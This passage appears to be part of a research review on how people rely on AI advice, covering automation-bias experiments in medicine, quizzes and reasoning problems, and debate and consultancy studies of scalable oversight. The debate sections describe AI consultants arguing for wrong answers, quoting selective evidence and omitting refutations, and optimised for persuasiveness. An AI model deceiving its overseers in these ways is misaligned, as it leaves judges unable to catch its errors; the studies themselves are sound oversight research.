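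The evaluators scored 75%, so they missed all 15 points. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to switch as often as the evaluators did. With 54 switches, all to right advice, it would correct 54 of the 60 initial errors and keep all 30 right answers that the AI contradicted. Its score would be (90 + 54 + 30)/200 = 87%. The missing 15 points therefore have two parts:

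- **Reliance loss** comes from switching too often or too seldom. It is 90 − 87 = 3 points, or 20% of the total.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from switching on the wrong items. It is 87 − 75 = 12 points, or 80% of the total.

The ideal decision-maker would switch on 60 of the 90 disagreements, or 67%. The evaluators switched on only 60%, so they were underreliant overall by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though they gave up 40% of their right answers for wrong advice. Both can be true because they switched slightly too rarely and often on the wrong items.

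The split depends heavily on the benchmark. The 90% figure holds only if a perfect reasoner could always tell who was right, which may be false for a blurred image or a prediction about the future. If the items instead contain no more information than the evaluators already use, nobody could have a d′ above 0.78, and the best possible score would be the peak of the reliance curve, about 76.5%. An ideal decision-maker limited to 54 switches would then score 75%, the same as the evaluators, so all of the loss would be reliance loss and training people to spot errors would not help.

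Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is hard to estimate. When every item is unique, as texts usually are, treating the collected data as complete means that the ideal decision-maker in effect knows every correct answer. They use this result as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar items, so that the ideal decision-maker knows only whether the person or the AI does better in each group. The method also assumes that people form their own answer, consult the AI's, and choose one of the two, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people can choose a value in between.

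Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did switch to the AI's answer more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. They conclude that an explanation should help people see when the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their trust in it overall. Their main analysis uses the upper-bound benchmark, which tends to make discrimination loss look large, but they report that the conclusions held with grouped items.

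In another of the experiments, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that answering first made people follow the AI at closer to the ideal rate overall, but didn't help them notice its mistakes.

In the third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The benchmark was therefore barely above the baseline, which made the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI could do better together.

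### Richer displays of advice

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether seeing more of an AI's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes. Each of the 240 participants saw one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed added one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts.

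People with the richest display followed both right and wrong advice more often. Compared with the plainest display, discernment (d′) rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion (c) fell from −0.31 to −0.56. Even if all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.14, twice the difference. The criterion clearly changed, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in discernment.

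The researchers measured "appropriate reliance" mainly by the share of final decisions that were correct. Explanations raised that share significantly, by 2.9 points. But the researchers did not detect a difference in how explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice, and they warn against reading the gain as better discernment.

On cars where the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing the verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted.

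By design, the overall verdict was equally accurate whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation anyway. All the verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. In ordinary use, disagreement between verdicts might well predict errors, and people who received feedback might learn to use it as a warning. Participants received no feedback, so the experiment did not test this.

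### Following and the AI's confidence

Another kind of reliance curve plots how often people follow advice against the confidence the AI displays. The experimenter takes the trials where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, sorts them into confidence bands, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculates the share of advice that people follow in each band. A flat curve means people ignore the confidence figure. If they use it sensibly, the curve rises, because higher displayed confidence exceeds more people's confidence in their own answers.

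A plot of how often people follow advice at each confidence level should have separate lines for right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives 200 pieces of advice, half with 55% confidence and half with 90%, and both figures match its accuracy. People look only at the confidence figure, and follow 40% of the less confident advice and 80% of the more confident advice. Overall, they follow 94 of the 145 right answers (65%) and 26 of the 55 wrong ones (47%), which gives a d′ of about 0.45. But at each confidence level they follow right and wrong advice equally often, so the two lines coincide, which shows that all of their apparent discernment comes from the AI's confidence figures.

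If the AI displayed the same figures but was equally accurate at both levels, the same people would follow 60% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and their d′ would be zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that, in some settings, people would make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

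In their experiment with science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason compared an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy with a simulated overconfident one, which displayed confidence figures from the same range but was right 64% of the time instead of 71%. They plotted how often people switched answers against their trust in the AI, rather than against its confidence, and found that when trust was higher, people accepted more of both its right and wrong advice. In their experiment with doctors, participants accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

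An experimenter who plants errors must decide how much confidence to display with them. If every planted error has a low confidence score, people can avoid the errors by reading the score. They have to find something wrong with the advice itself when wrong and right advice have the same range of scores.

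## How often people follow wrong answers when solving problems

In experiments on problem solving, people have followed wrong AI answers from under 2% to about 80% of the time. Some of this spread comes from different denominators, since some rates include wrong answers that people would have given anyway. The experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and errors.

### When people choose to ask

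Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found one of the highest rates of people following wrong AI answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven short reasoning problems, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

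Participants could ask ChatGPT about each problem in a chat window, but did not have to. Hidden prompts randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. About half its answers were wrong.

The first experiment compared 238 people who had access to the chatbot with 121 who did not. Those with access used it on just over half the problems. When they used it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

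People followed wrong answers 79.8% of the time only on problems where they chose to ask the chatbot. They asked on 52.8% of the problems where it would be wrong, so they asked and then followed the wrong answer on about 42% of those problems. People who trusted AI more asked more often and were also more likely to follow wrong answers. The 79.8% rate would probably have been lower if the experiment had shown the chatbot's answers to everyone, because it would have included people who preferred to work alone.

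Many people would have given the tempting answer without any help. The group without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. When the chatbot was wrong, the group with access to it solved 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points fewer, whether or not they asked it for help. They asked on 52.8% of those problems. If the chatbot made no difference when they didn't ask, it lowered their success rate by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) when they did.

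When the chatbot was wrong, the people who asked it rejected its answer 20.2% of the time, so at most 20.2% of their own answers were right. Without the chatbot, they would have been right at most 47% of the time (20 + 27). By this estimate, its wrong answers led them to miss at least 27/47, or 57%, of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

The chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 in the group without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

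### When people don't know the answer

People can check the tempting answers in those problems with a little arithmetic. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* describes five experiments in which checking was much harder. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

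Some participants could also see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. The researchers had looked for details that people rarely describe online, so that the model would have to make something up. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, so the experiments don't show how often stronger models make such mistakes.

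When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. The AI also nearly eliminated "don't know" answers. Their share fell from 44% to 3% in the second experiment, the largest drop, and from 17–36% to 1–6% in the other four. The 17% comes from the only experiment that asked people how confident they were after each question, which the researchers suspect encouraged guessing.

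In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, 7% of answers were right, 1% were "don't know", and about 92% were wrong. Without the AI, about 38% were wrong. The researchers do not report how many of the wrong answers matched the AI's, so at most about 92% of answers did.

The researchers argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But this judges the decision to follow the advice by how the advice turned out. Participants knew very little about the model, not even its name. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films could reasonably prefer the chatbot's answer to leaving the question blank, especially when a wrong answer carries no penalty.

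The confidence ratings are better evidence of poor judgment. They rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it, which is very high for an unchecked answer about a minor detail. The group with the AI also answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of its members must have accepted a wrong answer when they would otherwise have known or guessed the right one.

### When people already have an answer

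Rates tend to be lower in two-stage trials that count only how often people abandon a correct first answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and 48% of the time when they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

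The 34% is close to the 28% that Schemmer and colleagues found with hotel reviews. The advice raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but people would have done slightly better by accepting the AI's answer every time.

Written explanations seemed to make some people much easier to mislead. Participants with no experience of AI who saw a written explanation gave up 73% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and accepted its advice 77% of the time when it was right. For experienced participants who saw the same kind of explanation, the figures were 37% and 51%. However, the groups with written explanations and bar charts took part in a later round with a different AI, so some of the difference between types of explanation may come from differences in the AIs' errors.

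Most people did not read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. The AI's advice on that item matched everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on advice that matched their answer as on advice that didn't. People are therefore likely to check an AI's advice least when it repeats their own mistake.

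The lowest rate comes from a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams, using questions that writers had made difficult for both people and AI. On each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided what to submit. The researchers planted no errors. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI used the right method but miscounted, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, which the team had already chosen and kept.

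Teams gave up 1.7% of their initially right answers for a wrong AI answer. That percentage seems to be out of all their initially right answers, including those to questions that one or both AIs also got right, so teams often saw little or no wrong advice. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up more than 10% of their right answers, which is more comparable with the rates from experiments in which people see a single wrong answer.

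Even the higher rate leaves out the questions on which the experts most needed help. In about half of all cases, teams had no first answer or were not confident in the one they had, and they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases. The experts were about as willing to accept an unverified answer as the people with the film questions. This was a good policy here because the AIs were usually right. Final accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 42.8% for the teams' first answers.

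### Experts and beginners

Wrong advice can make even very experienced radiologists much less accurate, though it affects them less than their less experienced colleagues. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

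*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast. In the experiment, 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

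Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. When the patient had cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 90.7% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 89.3% of cases with a wrong one.

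The advanced residents' ratings suggest that they noticed the AI's errors rather than ignoring the AI altogether. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong. For the early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

The advanced residents may have done better than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists because their task was easier. They read findings that someone had already described, whereas the radiologists had to interpret the images. There were also only ten advanced residents.

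Neither experiment had a baseline without AI assistance, so the early-stage residents' 32-point drop reflects both the benefit of reasonable estimates and the harm of wrong ones.

Physicians can also be misled by wrong advice from a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians relied too heavily on a model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that erroneous advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. But the review cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with design limitations, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

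In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was wrong on four of the 20 items in each condition. Without AI advice, the tutors got 52% of those items wrong and the others got 54% wrong. With advice, these error rates rose to 70% and 80%, averaged over the four ways of displaying it. The wrong advice therefore raised the tutors' error rate by less (18 points) than the others' (26 points), even though the two groups had similar error rates without it. This shows that resistance to wrong advice is not necessarily a sign of expertise.

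But the tutors also benefited less from right advice. On items where the AI was right, its advice cut their error rate from 25% to 18%, and the others' from 22% to 11%. The tutors were no more accurate than the others without AI advice, so they seem to have been warier of the AI without being better judges of praise. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, this wariness made them slightly less accurate overall. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so their training may not explain the difference.

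The evidence is also mixed on whether more able people use AI advice better. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often, but in the second they did not. In the quiz tournament, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI. Strong teams tended to reject correct advice, while weak teams tended to accept wrong advice.

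### Pay, feedback and time pressure

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would follow fewer wrong answers if they had more reason to be careful. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for participants who got neither rewards nor feedback. They followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

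This looks like better discernment of the chatbot's answers, but the participants had also become better at solving the problems themselves. Each person solved one of the seven problems without the chatbot, which gives an unassisted baseline:

| | Right without the chatbot | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Loss | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pay or feedback** | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points | 28% |
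| **Pay and feedback** | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points | 29% |

The figures for problems on which the chatbot was wrong include problems on which people didn't ask it. Pay and feedback made people more accurate with and without the chatbot, but wrong advice still reduced their number of correct answers by the same proportion. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had solved more of the problems themselves. The comparison is imprecise because the baseline rests on one problem per person, so pay and feedback could still have modestly reduced the harm. But the fall in agreement from 80% to 58% greatly overstates how much they protected people.

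Because pay and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered. Three of the film experiments tested pay alone. Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "don't know". Where advice was optional, they asked for it on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without these payments. Pay also raised the accuracy of people with AI advice by five to seven points. In two of the three experiments, it significantly increased their "don't know" answers, to 7% or 8%.

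These changes were far too small to keep participants from losing money. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded people of the rules before every question, paid participants with access to the AI got 16% of the answers right and said "don't know" 8% of the time. They got the other 76% wrong and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Paid participants without the AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who had written "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

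Pay did at least change the film participants' behaviour, unlike Beck and colleagues' bonus for the most accurate workers. This may be because every film question had money at stake.

Feedback may be more useful when people use the same AI repeatedly, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiment with a consistently wrong chatbot. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournament could also see the AIs succeed or fail. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the topics changed between rounds and the playoffs eliminated losing teams.

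In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong answers. 228 people had 30 seconds for each problem, and 257 had no time limit. The limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. But when people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% of the time without the limit. They also didn't ask the chatbot more often under time pressure.

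### Comparing the rates

To make the results easier to compare, the last column of the next table shows the share of right answers that people lost to wrong advice. For two-stage trials, this is the share of right first answers that people abandoned. For experiments with an unassisted group, it is the fall in accuracy divided by accuracy without advice.

| Task | How often the AI was wrong | What the reported rate covers | Reported rate | Right answers lost |
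|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | About half | Wrong answers followed, when people asked | 79.8% | At least 57% |
| Film details, no pay | Nearly always | Right answers, without and with AI access | 27.5% and 9.2% | 67% |
| Mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Incorrect classifications with wrong advice | 80% for inexperienced readers, 54% for very experienced ones | Unknown |
| Written breast-imaging cases | About half | Incorrect recommendations with wrong advice | 55% for early-stage residents, 11% for advanced ones | Unknown |
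| Praise by tutors | 4 in 20 | Incorrect judgments with wrong advice | 70% for tutors, 80% for others | 37% for tutors, 56% for others |
| Student dropout | 4 in 15 | Right first answers changed to match wrong advice | 34% | 34% |
| Quiz questions | About 41% for an average AI | Right first answers given up for a wrong AI answer | 1.7% | 1.7%, or over 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer |

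On this scale, the results are closer together. Outside the quiz tournament, people lost between about a third and two thirds of their right answers. Much of the gap between the 80% for reasoning problems and the 34% for student dropout disappears once the first figure excludes people who would have been wrong anyway.

The remaining differences are harder to explain because the tasks also differ in how easily people could check the advice. People can work through a reasoning problem, but most cannot recall the colour of a turtle in a film they may never have seen, which fits the large loss on film questions. However, none of these experiments varied only whether people could check an answer.

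The kind of error probably matters too. Shaw and Nave planted mistakes that people tend to make themselves, which should be unusually convincing. The wrong risk estimates given to radiology residents were far from reasonable ones, so a well-trained reader had a good chance of noticing them. The quiz AIs made their own mistakes, and a second AI often gave a different answer. To test this explanation, an experiment would have to give comparable people both planted errors and the AI's own errors on the same task.

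Making AI advice optional seems to offer little protection against wrong answers when most people choose to see it. The last two film experiments were nearly identical, except that one showed the AI's answer only on request and the other showed it automatically. Without pay, people with access to the AI got 11% of the questions right when they had to request its answer and 7% when it appeared automatically. "Don't know" answers almost disappeared in both experiments. The researchers ran the two experiments separately, so the comparison is not randomized.

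Researchers have tested pay, time limits, and pay combined with feedback by randomly assigning people to conditions. They can't randomly assign expertise, so they compare people who already have it with people who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The tutors and non-tutors, for example, differed in age. Among the radiology residents, seniority coincided with having completed a breast imaging rotation, so either general experience or that specific training could explain the result.

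Unlike most other participants, the quiz players were experts, worked in teams, committed to a first answer, saw advice from two AIs and competed for prizes. Any of these differences could have helped them keep their right answers. Giving the same questions to individual experts with one AI, and to teams of beginners with two, would start to show which differences mattered.

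## How judges respond when an AI argues for a wrong answer

In most of the problem-solving experiments, the AI gave an answer with a short explanation. In a consultancy, the AI argues for an answer, often over several rounds, and a judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

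### Assigned consultancy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the version in which the experimenter assigns a consultant an answer to argue for. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The consultant had read it, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. The consultant could show the judge short passages, highlighted to prove they were genuine, and the judge could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no other information.

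A judge who always defers to the consultant scores 50%, and so does one who always picks the opposite answer. If H is the share of right answers that a judge accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

accuracy = ½H + ½(1 − F) = 50% + ½(H − F).

Accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between H and F. Judges who become equally more trusting of right and wrong answers gain nothing.

The consultants in the main comparison were people, mostly members of a university debating team, who stood in for more capable future AI systems. Judges were right in 74% of 96 consultancies. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have accepted the right answer about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for it.

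GPT-4 was much less convincing than the human consultants when it argued for a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. In signal detection terms, judges were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones with both kinds of consultant (d′ was about 1.4 for people and 1.8 for GPT-4), but they leaned towards accepting the human consultants' answers and against accepting GPT-4's. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer when they caught it in a clumsy lie, but still had some doubts when it was honest. If the experiment had used only GPT-4, judges would have seemed hard to mislead because the model argued badly for wrong answers.

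In 52% of the mistaken judgments with human consultants, the judge had failed to find out what a dishonest consultant was leaving out. The consultant could quote genuine passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and omit the one that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but getting none didn't show that the consultant was dishonest, because an honest consultant would also have offered none.

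The judges' confidence ratings make the 74% look less impressive. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who assigned 50% to each answer and stopped at once would score −1. Judges with human consultants averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. They chose the right answer far more often than chance, but were so confident in some of their mistakes that, on this measure, they learned almost nothing from the consultations.

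### More persuasive consultants

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with GPT-4-Turbo as the consultant. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another model instance rated most persuasive. Their 21 human judges were right 78% of the time. In 74% of the mistaken judgments, the judge failed to get key evidence from the consultant, and in 14% the judge accepted the wrong answer without any plausible evidence for it.

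People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, although on a different set of questions. So a consultant that is wrong half the time can still help, because the passages it quotes are informative even though the side it takes is not.

Khan and colleagues varied the consultant model and the number of versions it wrote to see what happens as consultants improve, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The more often a consultant won the judge's agreement, the less accurate the judge became. By the formula above, this happens only if acceptance of wrong answers rises faster than acceptance of right ones. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selecting the most persuasive arguments mainly improved their case for wrong ones. Some decline is inevitable in this design because a consultant that always wins leaves the judge 50% accurate.

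There is much less evidence that stronger consultants make human judges less accurate. In a smaller experiment by Khan and colleagues, people found two weaker consultants less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, but the questions were different. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 and 74% with the more skilled human consultants, but the difference was not significant.

### Adding an opponent

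In a debate, a second expert argues for the other answer, so the judge doesn't have to guess what the first one is hiding. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, ten percentage points more than in consultancies, and needed an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. The evidence for the difference in accuracy was modest (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancies only partway through the study, when the mix of participants had changed. But Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point advantage when GPT-4-Turbo did the arguing.

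Judges still made mistakes in debates, but usually for other reasons. In 46% of the mistaken judgments in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, since persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants had made the judge less accurate.

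Both experiments gave the experts a story to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the story and had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was supersonic aircraft. A person who believes such aircraft never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the right general belief about their topic and the rest with the wrong one. Each judge chose between two statements, saw a single debate or consultancy, and chose again.

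Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group began ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct, which makes the contrast less clear. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the nine-point difference in final accuracy a 95% interval of about −6 to 24 points.

The next table compares the three experiments. Its fourth column shows how much more often judges accepted a consultant's right answers than its wrong ones, calculated from the judges' accuracy.

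| Judges | Experts | Accuracy with one consultant | Gap in acceptance | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People quoting a story | 74% | 48 points | 84% |
| People | GPT-4 quoting a story | 80% | 60 points | 78% |
| People | GPT-4-Turbo quoting a story | 78% | 56 points | 88% |
| Language models | GPT-4-Turbo quoting a story | 54% | 8 points | 76% |
| People | Claude Opus 4.5 without a story | 49% | −2 points | 58% |

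With Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant, people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all. This may be due to the model's skill or to the lack of quotations that judges could trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from their set-up, model judges became less accurate in both debates and consultancies because lying was easier. An experiment that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a story to quote from would help separate the two explanations.

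*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, this time on disputed factual claims. People who judged the debates were right 70.1% of the time.

### When the AI picks its own side

In open consultancy, as in ordinary use, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so it is wrong only as often as usual rather than half the time. A judge who always defers to the AI therefore scores as well as the AI does.

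A judge can do well in assigned consultancy and still make an open one worse. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, like the judges with human consultants. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge scores

0.90 × 88% + 0.10 × 60% = 85%,

which is five points worse than accepting everything. Such a judge improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than 83% of the time. In practice, people would probably accept more of a better AI's answers, both right and wrong.

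Assigned consultancy measures whether judges can tell a good case from a bad one when the side the AI argues gives them no clue about which answer is right. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and so reward whatever sounds true. Open consultancy measures whether the judge improves on an AI that is usually right, and how many of the AI's own mistakes the judge accepts.

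Comparing a new oversight method with assigned consultancy can make the method look better than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but warned that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably easy to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore compared debate with a form of consultancy that did not force the AI to defend false answers. Recchia and colleagues add that assigned consultancy cannot show what happens when judges know that the AI is usually right, since knowing this may make them less critical.

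In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it takes to be true, so the results provide little evidence about models that try to deceive. Recchia and colleagues note that the term originally referred to an AI trained to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible. Neither they nor Kenton and colleagues trained their consultants this way, so both tested weaker consultants than the original idea called for.

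### Judging an AI that is usually right

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. The participants credited tactics such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the questions about factual knowledge: people answered the ones they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

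Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and a model is right on 60% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guesses on the questions they don't know, they score 55%. If they copy the model on those questions instead, they score 40% + 0.60 × 60% = 76%, without ever judging whether the model is right. If a later model also correctly answers every question the person knows, the person scores no higher this way than the model does alone.

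The transcripts fit this explanation. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.6 and 5.8). On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages was unrelated to whether they answered correctly. But people may have sent more messages on harder questions, so the pattern does not show that cross-examination was useless.

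Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. The 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and then gave new probabilities. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each person three questions that it had got right and one that it had got wrong. They told participants that the assistant was right most of the time but not always.

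People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's own 75%. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong, and must have been right on about 82% of those where it was right. Compared with always deferring to the model, they gained about 9 points by rejecting wrong answers and lost about 13 by failing to accept right ones.

The 72 successes overstate how well people resisted bad advice. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, people consulted an outside source (one), already knew the answer (one), learned nothing useful (six), or seem to have selected the opposite of what they meant (four). In the remaining 40, which made up 21% of the questions on which the model had been wrong, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the right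 answer from them, or both. Looking for contradictions may not work with a more capable model, because it may be consistently wrong.

People's probabilities were somewhat sensitive to the model's errors. On average, their log-odds moved towards its original answer by 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. The average over all questions was 1.33, whereas the verdict alone of an AI that is right 75% of the time justifies a shift of 1.10. People had also heard the model's reasons, so the larger shift is not necessarily a mistake.

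Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, participants who read the arguments were more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong.

The two-sided arguments may have made people warier in general. Those who read them moved less towards the model's answer (1.07 compared with 1.60), and the researchers found no clear sign that this difference depended on whether the answer was wrong. But general wariness would also make people less accurate when the model was right, and the researchers did not find that. The probabilities people gave after reading both arguments also predicted less well which answers were right, apparently because these people were less confident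 in an AI that was usually right.

The chance of a bonus had no detectable effect. Participants could earn £6 if a model that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate, but none did. The best transcript raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The participant who produced it had held unusually long conversations, which may have helped simply by making the model reconsider its answers.

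### Checking the answer online

People in that experiment could check GPT-3.5 only by asking it more questions. In a larger study, Recchia and colleagues let 106 freelancers research each answer online for about 20 minutes. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions on the same kinds of topics. For each one, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's written answer, after reading it, and after their research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers again knew only that it was right most of the time.

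Half of them also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to check. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained that one option used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming. In its guidance, it suggested looking up both words.

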